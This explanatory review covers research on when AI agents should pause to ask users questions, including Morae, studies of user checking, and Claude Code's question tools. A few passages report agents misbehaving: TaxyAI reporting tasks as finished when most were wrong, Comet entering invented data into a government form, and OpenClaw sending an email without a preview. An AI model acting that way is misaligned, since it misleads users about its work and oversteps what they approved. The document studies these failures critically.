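The choice of simulated user can also change a result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the agent the same but switched the simulated user from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5, and the agent's success rate rose from 67% to 76%. They also tested people in four countries and found that a single simulated user can't represent everyone. In the United States, the agent succeeded on 51% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American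 Vernacular English. The simulated results were also less accurate at predicting results for African American Vernacular English speakers.

Making a simulated user more realistic is difficult. When Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5 mini to behave more like their participants, some of its habits improved, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *MultiVerse* (2026) uses a simulated user designed for reliability rather than realism. It answers only from a list of hidden details and declines other questions. Reviewers found that it followed its rules in 97 of 100 conversations.

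Simulated users can make questions seem less useful than they are by revealing too much at the start, or more useful by answering every question fully. The gains in LHAW, for instance, would probably be smaller with people who give partial answers.

Large effects found with simulated users are more likely to appear with real people too. In a separate test on 24 Ask2Decide tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's first plan was infeasible on 14 tasks with the default simulated user and 16 with CalOp, but on only one or two when the operator provided all the facts at the start. The sessions with people showed the same pattern: 33% of first plans were infeasible when the agent had to ask and 6% when it didn't. A gain of a few percentage points, such as the one from Deng and colleagues' clarifier, could disappear with a different simulated user. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad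 comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents rank in the same order.

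## A web agent that pauses so blind users can choose

The operators in Ask2Decide could inspect each plan before accepting it, but a blind person who gives an agent a task on a website often can't tell which options the agent had. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, also called Morae, that operates websites for blind and low-vision people and pauses when the user should make a choice.

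Many blind people use a screen reader, which reads out a page one item at a time. Agents point and click as sighted people do, so sighted users can follow along. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) points out that pointing and clicking doesn't match how blind people use a computer.

Before building Morae, the researchers had four blind or low-vision people spend a week using a version of TaxyAI, an ordinary open-source web agent. The participants made 576 requests that the websites could fulfill, and the agent reported finishing 484 of them. It had done only 189 of those correctly. It had failed at 113, and in the other 182 it had made a choice the user hadn't specified. Most of those 182 requests left out details or used vague terms such as "best chocolate", but in 75 cases several options fit the request and the agent picked one.

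In interviews afterwards, participants said that in 95% of such cases they hadn't known there was more than one valid option. Four people are too few for a precise figure, but the result suggests that users rarely discover these choices on their own.

The agent had instructions to ask for confirmation before a purchase, but this wouldn't have solved the problem, because an approval prompt can name the chosen product without mentioning two others at the same price.

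### How Morae decides to pause

Morae extends TaxyAI and runs on GPT-4o. At each step, the model receives the user's request, a simplified version of the page's code, a screenshot and a record of its earlier actions.

Morae first identifies *critical actions*, which apply the user's stated preferences or reveal details needed to judge whether there is a choice to make. Sorting products by price can do both. Morae normally completes these actions before it considers pausing.

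The model then writes questions for itself, such as whether several items fit the request or whether the user left out a date. It answers each one "yes", "no", "unanswerable and proceed" or "not important and proceed". Let *A* be 1 if any answer is "yes" and 0 otherwise. Let *I* be 1 if Morae has collected enough detail for the user to make an informed choice. Morae then follows this rule:

$$
\text{next step}=
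\begin{cases}
\text{carry out critical actions} & \text{if any remain}\\
\text{pause and ask the user} & \text{if } A=1 \text{ and } I=1\\
\text{gather more details} & \text{if } A=1 \text{ and } I=0\\
\text{continue} & \text{if } A=0
\end{cases}
$$

The third line stops Morae from asking before it can describe the options. But the same model writes and answers the questions, so Morae will miss a choice that none of its questions cover.

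### From request to cart

Suppose a user asks Morae to "add the cheapest sweetened sparkling water to my cart" on Target's website. Morae searches for the product and sorts the results by price. It finds three flavors tied for the lowest price, with different customer ratings.

More than one product fits, so *A* is 1. If Morae doesn't yet have the flavors and ratings, *I* is 0 and Morae collects them. It then pauses, plays a tone, and shows the options and how they differ in a small form that works with a screen reader. The user selects one, and Morae adds it to the cart and plays a confirmation sound. The user can also have a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, check the result. However, people may check less after answering a question, as the next section discusses.

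If Morae had asked "Which flavor?" before searching, the user might have named one that costs more. TaxyAI and OpenAI's web agent Operator handled the same request without asking the user to choose.

### Values the page has filled in

A detail missing from the user's request is harder to notice when the website has already filled it in. A flight-booking page may start with a default date, travel class and one passenger, so the form looks complete even if the user mentioned none of them. When a user asked TaxyAI for a flight from San Francisco to Austin, it kept all three defaults without checking with the user.

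Morae is instructed to report such defaults, explain what accepting them would mean, and ask for confirmation if the user's request didn't specify a choice. If someone asks for the fastest flight between two cities without giving dates, Morae lists the missing details and the page's defaults in one form. The user can change the date and leave the rest alone, which is easier than answering a separate question about each field.

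Asking about every default would still be tedious, since most shoppers want a quantity of one. Morae can skip a default it classifies as "not important", but then the user depends on the model's judgment again. Peng and colleagues don't report how often Morae handled defaults correctly.

A company may also set its website's defaults to benefit itself. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) added deceptive designs to real shopping sites, including preselected extras such as a $99.99-a-year membership. The 29 people tested avoided the preselected option only 44% of the time, and the five agents avoided it only 13% to 37% of the time. The differences between people and individual agents weren't statistically significant.

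An OpenAI agent often asked for confirmation during these tasks. The researchers had a language model answer "yes" to requests for permission and tell the agent to use its own judgment on most other questions. The test therefore doesn't show whether a real user's answers would have helped.

Preselected products still influence what agents buy, even with newer models. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) found this in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, which covers 3,600 simulated grocery trips with six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. More reasoning weakened the effect, mainly in the larger models, but made agents more responsive to social influence. An agent that reasons for longer may therefore still need to tell the user what the page had preselected.

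Agents sometimes choose a standard option even when the user has specified a value. Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, recorded 1,258 commands that eight blind people gave a desktop agent over three weeks. When users asked for custom margins in Word, the agent sometimes chose the "Normal" or "Narrow" setting instead. Errors of this kind accounted for 11.4% of GPT-5's unsuccessful attempts. Asking the user a question wouldn't address the cause, because the user had already said what they wanted.

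### Pausing at the right moment

Peng and colleagues tested Morae on 256 tasks from the field study, half of which needed a question. To succeed on those, an agent had to pause at exactly the step that human reviewers had marked. On the others, it had to finish without pausing. The researchers also tested Operator and three simpler versions of Morae, running each task three times:

| Method | Success when a question was needed | Success when none was needed | Share of pauses that were correct | Share of needed pauses made |
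|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted to pause when unsure | 18.0% | 33.1% | 60.0% | 18.6% |
| Checks for choices once, at the start | 32.3% | 25.0% | 30.2% | 40.8% |
| Checks at every step | 41.1% | 27.9% | 32.6% | 57.9% |
| Operator | 50.8% | 55.5% | 58.7% | 59.1% |
| Morae | 65.6% | 44.8% | 59.7% | 69.8% |

The version that checked at every step made about two wrong pauses for every right one, while Morae made about two wrong pauses for every three right ones. The difference comes from Morae's planning, which puts critical actions before questions. Looking before asking helps here, as it did for the customer-service agents that could look up records as well as ask.

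Morae's overall success rate was 55.2%, against 53.1% for Operator, but that small lead depends on the mix of tasks. In the field study, only about a third of the feasible requests were known to need a question. At that rate, Operator would succeed on about 54% of tasks and Morae on about 51%. Morae is still better for users who would rather have an unnecessary pause than have the agent make a choice without telling them.

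### What ten users achieved

The user study had 10 participants aged 28 to 55, seven of them totally blind and three legally blind. All had extensive experience with screen readers, but none had used a web agent. In two-hour video sessions, they tried Morae, Operator and TaxyAI in varying order.

There were three tasks on each of three websites. On Target, participants added the highest-rated beer to the cart, looked up a video game deal and bought best-selling shorts. In Google Calendar, they turned off a notification, added an event and changed one. In Google Docs, they reviewed recent edits, inserted page numbers and added a block of code. The table shows the averages per participant:

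| Measured outcome | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of nine | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Time per task | 56 seconds | 87 seconds | 129 seconds |

Participants completed more tasks with Morae and made more choices that matched their preferences, but each task took about 43 seconds longer than with Operator. Their choices also varied more from person to person, as one would expect if people with different tastes were choosing for themselves.

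Morae may have matched users' preferences more often largely because it finished more tasks. All three agents produced about three choices that matched users' preferences for every four tasks they completed. However, the two measures may overlap, since a task can fail because the agent made the user's choice for them.

The study also can't isolate the effect of pausing, because the agents differed in other ways. Morae had sounds for each action, forms designed for screen readers and a way to check results, which TaxyAI lacked. Operator ran in a remote browser and showed its work as streamed images, which a screen reader can't read. The study also had only 10 people and nine tasks, so the size of the benefit could be quite different with other users and tasks.

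OpenAI has also changed Operator since the study, merging it into ChatGPT in July 2025 (*Introducing Operator*, 2025). The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* reports that the successor needs the user's input for steps such as checkout, but can sometimes continue if the user doesn't answer a question.

### What users said about interruptions

All 10 participants preferred Morae. On a seven-point scale, they gave it an average of 6.7 for control over choices. For usefulness, they gave it 6.5, compared with 5.6 for Operator. These opinions came after a short first use and don't show whether people would tolerate the pauses every day.

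Participants valued hearing about alternatives but differed on how often the agent should pause. One was comfortable letting the agent proceed alone and suggested that each user set how often it stops. Another wanted to know how confident the agent was in its suggestions, to help decide when to step in. Peng and colleagues propose scoring how necessary each pause is, with a lower threshold for pausing before payments than before scrolling. The proposal resembles Horvitz's thresholds, but they haven't tested it.

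The blind users in the later desktop study also wanted to be consulted before consequential steps, and one told Kodandaram and colleagues, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." A low-vision engineer had a similar complaint about Comet, a browser with a built-in agent. Colazzo and Anzillotti (2026), in *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies*, watched Comet fill in a government form with invented data and choose a product option without telling the engineer. The engineer was their only participant, so the study can't show how often this happens.

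### Regret over a successful task

People can also object to an action they requested. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, asked whether users regret delegating a task because the output is wrong or because the agent exceeds its authority. They had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that can edit files and send messages. The students rated each task from 1 to 5:

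| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which assignment file to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest aspect of the email task, and 18 wanted a preview, although most considered the email itself adequate or good. Few felt a strong need for the agent to ask before checking the assignment, even though submitting the wrong file could hurt their grade. They could verify the agent's answer before acting on it, but the agent had already sent the email.

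The researchers call this regret *delegation regret* and conclude that it came from the agent exceeding its authority. The evidence only partly supports this. The email also had the lowest success rating, so its quality may have contributed to the regret. The study didn't measure regret on a scale, and it asked students what was confusing or risky about each task, which invites complaints. Every student also did the tasks in the same order, which could have affected their responses.

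Whether the agent exceeded its authority is also debatable, since the task was to draft and send an email. One student acknowledged having told OpenClaw to send it, but had not approved the wording and still expected a chance to review the text and add or remove something.

A clarifying question probably wouldn't have prevented this regret, because the instruction to send was clear. Asking what to include might have improved the email, but the student still wouldn't have seen the final text. An approval prompt showing the whole draft fits the complaint better. When students were asked which safeguards they wanted, 15 chose better previews and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts. The researchers didn't test an agent with either safeguard, so they can't say how much regret these would prevent.

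A clear report may be enough when a side effect is harmless. Eight students were surprised that OpenClaw had saved a schedule to their folder, and one complained that it "failed to mention" the extra file.

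## An experiment on how people check answers after being questioned

A clarifying question can improve an assistant's work, but it may also change how carefully the user checks that work. Studies with people have mostly measured whether users like the questions. For example, *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) found that people with health questions valued an assistant that asked for details first, even if the answer took several turns.

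Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, studied what people did after receiving an assistant's answer. People who had answered questions first spent less time on the assistant's recommendation and accepted more recommendations that contained a mistake.

### Six decisions with planted mistakes

Each of the 180 participants used a chat assistant for three of six everyday decisions: buying earbuds, buying a smart lock, planning a night in New York, renting an apartment, buying a car and arranging a group dinner. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the rest got recommendations without any questions.

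Each decision had three parts. Every part came with a requirement, which stayed on the screen throughout, and a preference that the request left open. These were the three parts of the smart-lock decision, in which a neighbor needs to get in every day to look after a cat:

| Part | Preference the assistant could ask about | Requirement | Planted mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | Replace the lock or keep the current deadbolt | The quoted price includes a keypad | The keypad costs extra |
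| Installation | Do it yourself or pay someone | Finished within one week | A bracket takes two weeks to arrive |
| Access | Leave the door code active or approve each visit | Covers all eleven daily visits | The access schedule covers seven days |

Suppose the assistant asks about installation and the participant chooses to do it themselves. The correct answer recommends self-installation and says it can be finished within five days. The flawed answer also recommends it, at the same price of $0, but adds that the mounting bracket takes two weeks to arrive. This answer follows the participant's choice but misses the deadline they gave at the start. The question couldn't have prevented this mistake, because it was about the method and the assistant already had the deadline.

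The researchers prepared all the answers in advance, with one paragraph for each part. Each participant saw one answer that met every requirement and two answers that each broke one requirement. For people who answered questions, one mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about and the other was in the part it hadn't. Each of the 18 possible mistakes appeared equally often in the two kinds of part, so a difference between the two kinds can't come from some mistakes being easier to spot.

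Participants could find every error by comparing the answer with the list of requirements. The instructions told them to do this but never mentioned errors. In a pilot with 21 people, six found a broken requirement and one found a factual error, so the main experiment used only broken requirements.

### Less time and more acceptance

After reading an answer, participants either marked the paragraphs they wanted changed or said they would use the answer as it was. Anyone who wanted a change wrote a request to the assistant. The table compares the two groups:

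| Measure | No questions | Two questions | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Average time evaluating it | 81 seconds | 60 seconds | Yes |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Flawed answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Flawed paragraphs left unchanged | 57% | 66% | No |
| Mistakes named in a request | 38% | 30% | No |
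| Mistakes people later said they had noticed | 50% | 40% | No |
| Answers for which people opened a source | 46% | 37% | No |

People who had answered questions also spent less time reading the correct answers, 53 seconds compared with 76. The mistakes the other group found therefore don't fully explain why it spent longer reading.

Participants also accepted more flawed answers when the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about (60%) than when it was in the other part (43%). The 43% is close to the 39% for people who got no questions, so most of the extra acceptance came from the parts the questions had covered. Participants also named the mistake less often in those parts (23% compared with 37%). Both differences were significant, but the difference in how often people said they had noticed the mistake (37% compared with 43%) was not.

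All of the nonsignificant results point toward weaker checking, and Zheng and colleagues say that measuring effects of this size would require a larger study. The results therefore don't show that questions left error detection unchanged.

Accepting a whole answer is also an imperfect sign that someone missed a mistake. Without questions, the assistant chose between the open preferences at random, so people sometimes asked for a change because they wanted the other option. Such requests followed 19% of answers without questions and 11% with them. Some people who weren't asked questions may therefore have rejected a flawed answer because they wanted a quieter hotel, without noticing that the hotel was over budget. A more direct measure is whether people left the flawed paragraph itself unchanged, and the difference between the groups on that measure wasn't significant.

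Participants in both groups could somewhat distinguish correct answers from flawed ones. Those who weren't asked questions accepted correct answers 22 percentage points more often than flawed ones, and those who were asked questions did so 24 points more often. The questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any answer, rather than worse at telling correct answers from flawed ones.

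Even the group without questions named the mistake in only 38% of flawed answers, although 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compare options and check details when they use AI. People left the flawed paragraph unchanged in 24% of the cases where they later said they had noticed the mistake, and in 90% of the cases where they said they had only suspected something. They reported this after the researchers had explained the mistakes, so some may have overestimated what they noticed at the time.

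### Feeling understood, and other explanations

In conversation, people ask and answer questions until they believe they understand each other well enough to go on. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people do the same with an assistant. Someone who answers a question about installation and then sees their choice in the recommendation may feel that installation is settled and stop checking it.

The participants' ratings fit this explanation. On a seven-point scale, people who had answered questions rated the assistant 5.4 for understanding what mattered to them, compared with 4.9 in the other group. They also felt less need to double-check its answers (5.1 compared with 5.7) and felt they had fewer requirements to keep track of. Their general trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly, so the questions seem to have affected how they saw these particular answers. But because participants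 gave the ratings at the end of the study, the ratings can't show that feeling understood caused the weaker checking.

Fatigue is an unlikely cause. Participants rated the extra effort of answering questions at only 2.8 out of 7, and the two groups found evaluating the answers about equally demanding. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020) found in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* that people were willing to answer 11 to 21 questions on average, while this experiment asked six in total. Tired people would probably also miss mistakes everywhere, not mainly in the parts they had discussed.

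The possibility that better-fitting answers caused the difference is harder to rule out. Paragraphs on the parts the assistant had asked about always followed the participant's choice, while the remaining paragraph followed an option picked at random. People may have read that paragraph more critically because it recommended something they didn't want, and so found its mistake. This would explain the gap between 60% and 43% just as well as feeling understood does. Zheng and colleagues think both causes contributed, but acknowledge that their experiment can't separate them.

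Some evidence suggests that personalization doesn't always make people more accepting. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people using a chatbot personalized through memory or a survey were less likely to take its advice in the first session than people using an ordinary one. However, a generally personalized chatbot differs from an answer that follows a choice the user just made.

The exchange itself may also have an effect. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that a conversation with an AI adviser persuaded people much more than a one-line statement of its answer. This supports the idea only indirectly, because the adviser could argue for its answer during the conversation, while an assistant that asks a clarifying question isn't arguing for anything.

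Finally, people who have already thought about two parts of a decision may read about them faster. This could explain some of the time saved, but not why they felt less need to check.

An experiment could separate these causes by asking some people questions and ignoring their replies, and by giving others a well-fitting answer without asking them anything. If people check less because an answer fits them well, an assistant that fills in their preferences from memory could have the same effect without asking questions.

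### How many mistakes questions must prevent

The researchers planted a mistake in two-thirds of the answers in each group. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to mistakes, but not how many mistakes the questions would have prevented. A real assistant that asks good questions should make fewer mistakes.

Suppose an assistant makes a mistake in 20 of every 100 answers when it doesn't ask questions. At the rates in the experiment, users accept 39% of the flawed answers, or about 8. If the assistant asks questions and still makes 20 mistakes, users accept 52% of them, or about 10. To bring the number back to 8, asking questions would have to reduce the mistakes from 20 to 15.

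The same proportion applies whatever the starting rate. If *e*₀ is the error rate without questions and *e*₁ the rate with them, users accept fewer flawed answers overall only when

$$0.52\,e_1 < 0.39\,e_0, \quad \text{or} \quad e_1 < 0.75\,e_0$$

Questions must therefore prevent at least a quarter of all mistakes to make up for weaker checking. The experiment is small, so this figure is uncertain. A rough 95% interval runs from about 5% to 40%. The figure also depends on where the remaining mistakes are and on how we measure acceptance:

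| What is compared | Accepted without questions | Accepted with questions | Share of mistakes that questions must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flawed answers | 39% | 52% | 25% |
| Mistake in a part the assistant asked about | 39% | 60% | 35% |
| Mistake in the other part | 39% | 43% | 9% |
| Flawed paragraph left unchanged | 57% | 66% | 14% |

Questions can prevent more errors than this when an agent lacks essential information. In LHAW, asking questions more than halved Claude Opus 4.5's failures on tool-use tasks with missing information.

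But questions can't prevent mistakes that aren't caused by missing information, such as ignoring a deadline the user has already given. If only 4 of the 20 mistakes come from missing information, even perfect questions would leave 16. Users would then accept about 8.3 flawed answers, compared with 7.8 if the assistant had asked nothing.

Each question cost 50 cents in the earlier examples, and weaker checking adds to that. If one answer in ten contains an unrelated mistake that would cost $40, and a question makes users 13 percentage points more likely to accept the mistake, the question costs another 52 cents on average. Users may not notice this added cost when they are asked an unnecessary question.

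Questions also have a benefit. Users would immediately accept about 61 of the 80 correct answers in the example if they had been asked questions first, compared with 49 if they had not. Some of the people who rejected a correct answer wanted a different option, and questions would have saved them a round of changes.

These rates may not carry over to real purchases. Participants were choosing a lock they would never install, and they might have checked more carefully if their own money had been at stake. The answers were only about 200 words long, and people may check longer ones less thoroughly. Everyone in the experiment also had to review the answer before using it, whereas an agent that acts as soon as the user replies gives the user no chance to catch a mistake first.

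### Good and bad questions in web search

Participants rated the questions in this experiment about 8 out of 10 for usefulness. Many assistants will ask worse ones. In an earlier study of web search, *Users Meet Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) found that good questions helped people find relevant information and made them more satisfied, but poor and even middling questions did harm. A search engine that can't ask a good question might therefore do better to ask none.

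In March 2023, Zou, Sun and colleagues reported a further study of 89 people in *Asking Clarifying Questions*. The study examined what happens when a search engine asks several questions in a row. One task was to gather information for a vacation in Bellevue, Washington. A good question was which Bellevue the person meant, with five possibilities listed. A middling one was whether they needed information about Bellevue in Nebraska, and a poor one was what they wanted to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York.

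Some people saw no questions at all, while others saw only questions of one quality:

| Questions shown | Satisfaction, out of 5 | Correct results saved | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 1.9 | 67 seconds |
| Good only | 3.65 | 3.0 | 90 seconds |
| Middling only | 3.63 | 1.6 | 56 seconds |
| Poor only | 3.00 | 2.2 | 69 seconds |

Satisfaction and the share of correct results were highest after good questions, and satisfaction was lowest after poor ones. However, the paper marks none of these differences from the group without questions as statistically significant. Satisfaction was nearly as high after middling questions as after good ones, so the case against middling questions is weaker here than in the earlier study.

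A poor question may also affect what people do after the next one. People spent an average of 18 seconds on the search results after a good question that followed a poor one, compared with 31 seconds when it followed another good one. Zou and colleagues suggest that a bad first impression can last for the rest of the search.

People who saw no questions spent longer on each page of results, at 47 seconds. Reading times were also shorter after questions in the later experiment, but the difference here probably has a simpler cause. Each answer to a question produced a new page of results, so people who answered questions had more pages to look at and less reason to stay on any one. The search studies also measured whether people found good results, not whether they caught mistakes in a finished answer.

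### Getting people to check again

Zheng and colleagues suggest three ways to keep the benefits of questions without losing the user's attention, but they didn't test any of them.

One option is for the assistant to show what its questions settled and what remains open. The lock assistant could write, "You chose to install it yourself. I haven't compared the delivery date with your one-week deadline." The researchers warn against simply marking installation as "covered", which could make people even less likely to check it.

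The assistant could also double-check the parts of its answer that it had asked about, since users are most likely to miss mistakes there. This seems the most promising of the three options because it doesn't rely on the user's attention, although models told to look for conflicts also report some that don't exist.

The remaining suggestion is *cognitive forcing*, which means making people think about an answer before they can accept it. For example, the assistant could ask the user to compare the proposed installation date with their deadline. Other researchers have tested cognitive forcing, though not after clarifying questions, and the results are mixed.

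In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Before giving a final judgment, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, and another had to consider what would happen if a key step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

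The group that looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, but the difference was significant only when compared with the group that considered a changed step. The study therefore doesn't clearly show that looking for assumptions works better than no prompt. Participants also rated the less effective exercise as more helpful, so designers can't rely on users' opinions to choose between the two exercises.

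*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes similarly mixed results in other work. Cognitive forcing has reduced overreliance on AI in some one-off decisions, but three versions of it failed to reduce bias when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, requiring people to work on the task themselves before they saw the AI's advice didn't significantly improve their overall performance. When people could choose whether to see the advice, those who asked for it were more likely to follow it, whether it was right or wrong.

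People may also start checking again once they discover that an assistant makes mistakes. Jones and colleagues gave people an adviser that was either always right or always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the unreliable adviser persuaded them 48% of the time. Someone who buys the lock may get feedback only when the bracket fails to arrive, and the neighbor may already be at the door by then.

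## When Claude Code stops to ask its user

Most of the evidence so far comes from benchmarks and small experiments. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of real sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, which reads and edits a software project's files and runs commands. The study covers how often Claude Code stops to ask questions of users who are doing their own work.

### Questions with ready-made answers

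Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to add a login page to a booking app but doesn't say how customers should log in. Claude can call the AskUserQuestion tool, which shows the developer a question with a few answers to choose from, such as a password, a Google account or a link sent by email. The developer picks one and Claude continues.

The agent can ask up to four questions per call, with two to four options each, according to Anthropic's documentation for developers who build applications around it. A question can allow several selections, and the application can show a preview of each option when the choice is visual, such as a page layout. Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, has a very similar tool. According to Google's *Ask User Tool*, it also offers two to four options and pauses until the user answers or closes the form.

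Claude writes both the questions and the options, so the options may leave out what the user wants. Anthropic advises developers to add an "Other" choice with a text field and to send Claude what the user types. The application can also let the user dismiss the questions and type a general reply.

The agent can wait indefinitely for a reply. If the user may be away for hours, the application can save the session, shut the agent down and resume later.

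Approval prompts reach the application through the same channel as questions. The user can allow a command, change it first, or deny it and explain why. An approval prompt that accepts comments can therefore get some of the information a question would. In the earlier example, a shopper who refused to let an agent cancel the shoes still left it two orders to choose from. If the shopper can add "cancel the kettle instead", the agent also learns which order they meant.

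Claude can hand parts of a task to *subagents*, which are other copies of Claude, but subagents can't currently use the question tool. A subagent that finds an ambiguity has to guess or leave it to the main agent.

### Reviewing a plan instead of each step

By default, Claude Code needs permission to run commands and edit files. A task with forty such steps could produce forty prompts, and users sometimes stop paying attention to them. Anthropic introduced Plan Mode to address this. Claude explores the code, asks any questions and then proposes a plan. The user can edit the plan before approving it as a whole, and can still step in while Claude carries it out.

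For the login page, the plan might include a new table of customer accounts. A developer who wants customers to keep their existing accounts can remove that step before Claude writes any code. If they reviewed each action separately, the new table would be one command among forty, and they might approve it without seeing how it affected the whole design. Anthropic says users tend to care most about the overall strategy.

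People also supervise individual steps less on complex work. Anthropic examined tool calls made through its public API, which other companies use to build on Claude, and found some form of human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

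A plan can hide guesses. In *The model will hand you a confident plan for anything*, the developer Leth (2026) describes building an app with Claude Code. Claude proposed storing the user's list of categories in the app's settings, which seemed reasonable. Leth then asked what would happen if someone used the app on two devices. The settings didn't sync, so the categories wouldn't either, and the design had to change.

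Leth complains that a plan presents careful decisions and arbitrary defaults in the same confident tone, so reviewers tend to edit the details and leave the basic design alone. This is one developer's experience, but it suggests that Anthropic could test whether plans improve when Claude lists its assumptions separately, for example "I assumed that each customer uses one device."

### How often Claude Code asks

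Anthropic's February study compared Claude's questions with users' interruptions in 500,000 Claude Code sessions, using Claude to rate each task's complexity. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users interrupted only slightly more often on complex tasks than on simple ones. Claude also asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it.

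Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty, but the increase could also have other causes. Complex tasks usually have more steps, so there are more points where a question could arise. Users may also choose Plan Mode more often for complex work, and Claude asks more questions in that mode.

Complexity is also different from ambiguity. Writing a compiler from a complete specification is complex but may need no questions, while "clean up my files" is simple to carry out but vague. To test whether Claude asks when it should, researchers would have to compare clear and unclear requests of similar complexity, as AgentAbstain does with its paired tasks.

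The study measured how often Claude asks, but not how many errors its questions prevented. Anthropic could estimate this by turning off the question tool in a random share of sessions and comparing how often users later undo or correct the work with and without it. It could also have Claude record its best guess before each question. If users chose the same option in 90 of 100 cases, their answers would have changed only ten decisions.

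### Why Claude stops and why users interrupt

Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for stopping, using 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. A *turn* is the period from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. These were the most common reasons:

| Why Claude stopped | Share of stops | Why users interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
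| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
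| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Vague requests accounted for only about one in eight stops. Claude stopped much more often to offer a choice of approaches, which can be necessary even when the goal is clear. For example, a developer may know exactly what a login page should do but still need to choose between two ways of building it. Benchmarks that delete details from a request, such as LHAW, mostly test the less common case of vague requests.

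A third of the stops were to get test results, diagnostic information or access. An agent with more access to the user's systems could avoid some of these stops, but its mistakes could do more damage.

Users most often interrupted Claude to supply context or corrections (32% of interruptions), which suggests that Claude had often continued without information it needed. Some of these users may have been correcting an ordinary coding error, which a question from Claude might not have prevented. At least 14% of interruptions came from users who had enough help or wanted to take over, so an interruption doesn't always mean Claude made a mistake.

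All these figures come from one company's product in late 2025 and early 2026, and most of the work was software engineering. An agent that books travel might stop for different reasons.

### What Anthropic trains Claude to do

Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous scenarios it builds for this purpose, and reinforces pausing instead of assuming. It also trains Claude on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a long statement of the values and behavior it wants Claude to have. The constitution favors "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behavior may not always match the document.

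Rewarding a model for pausing could teach it to ask too much. Anthropic says it wants a balance, because an agent that stops at every possible question loses most of the autonomy that makes it useful. But its account describes only the reward for pausing, not a penalty for needless questions like the one Berant and colleagues used.

In AgentAbstain, Claude Opus 4.7 held back more reliably than Gemini 3.1 Pro but carried out fewer of the clear tasks. These results are consistent with Claude being trained to pause, but the two models differ in many other ways that could explain them.

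Anthropic cites the higher rate of questions on complex tasks as an indication of what its training achieves. But this evidence compares different tasks rather than models with and without the training. A model that had never seen the ambiguous scenarios might also ask more on complex tasks.

### When OpenAI's models should ask or assume

OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, and updated it on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to what people intend.

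An agent that goes beyond literal instructions has to decide when to check its interpretation. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article on the update to OpenAI's Model Spec, explains that the model should state its assumption or ask, rather than decide silently, when something is unclear or sensitive or an action would be costly. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent pays bills automatically but asks before paying one whose bank details have changed, because only the old details are confirmed and the new ones could come from a fraudster.

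Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a detailed commentary, adds further cases. Together, the two articles give these rules:

| Situation | What OpenAI wants the model to do |
|---|---|
| A request is ambiguous | Cover all the readings if possible, and seek clarification as needed |
| An action is unclear, sensitive or costly | State the assumption or ask |
| The user might not endorse the request on reflection | Check with the user |
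| The user makes a one-time request | Don't save it as a lasting preference |
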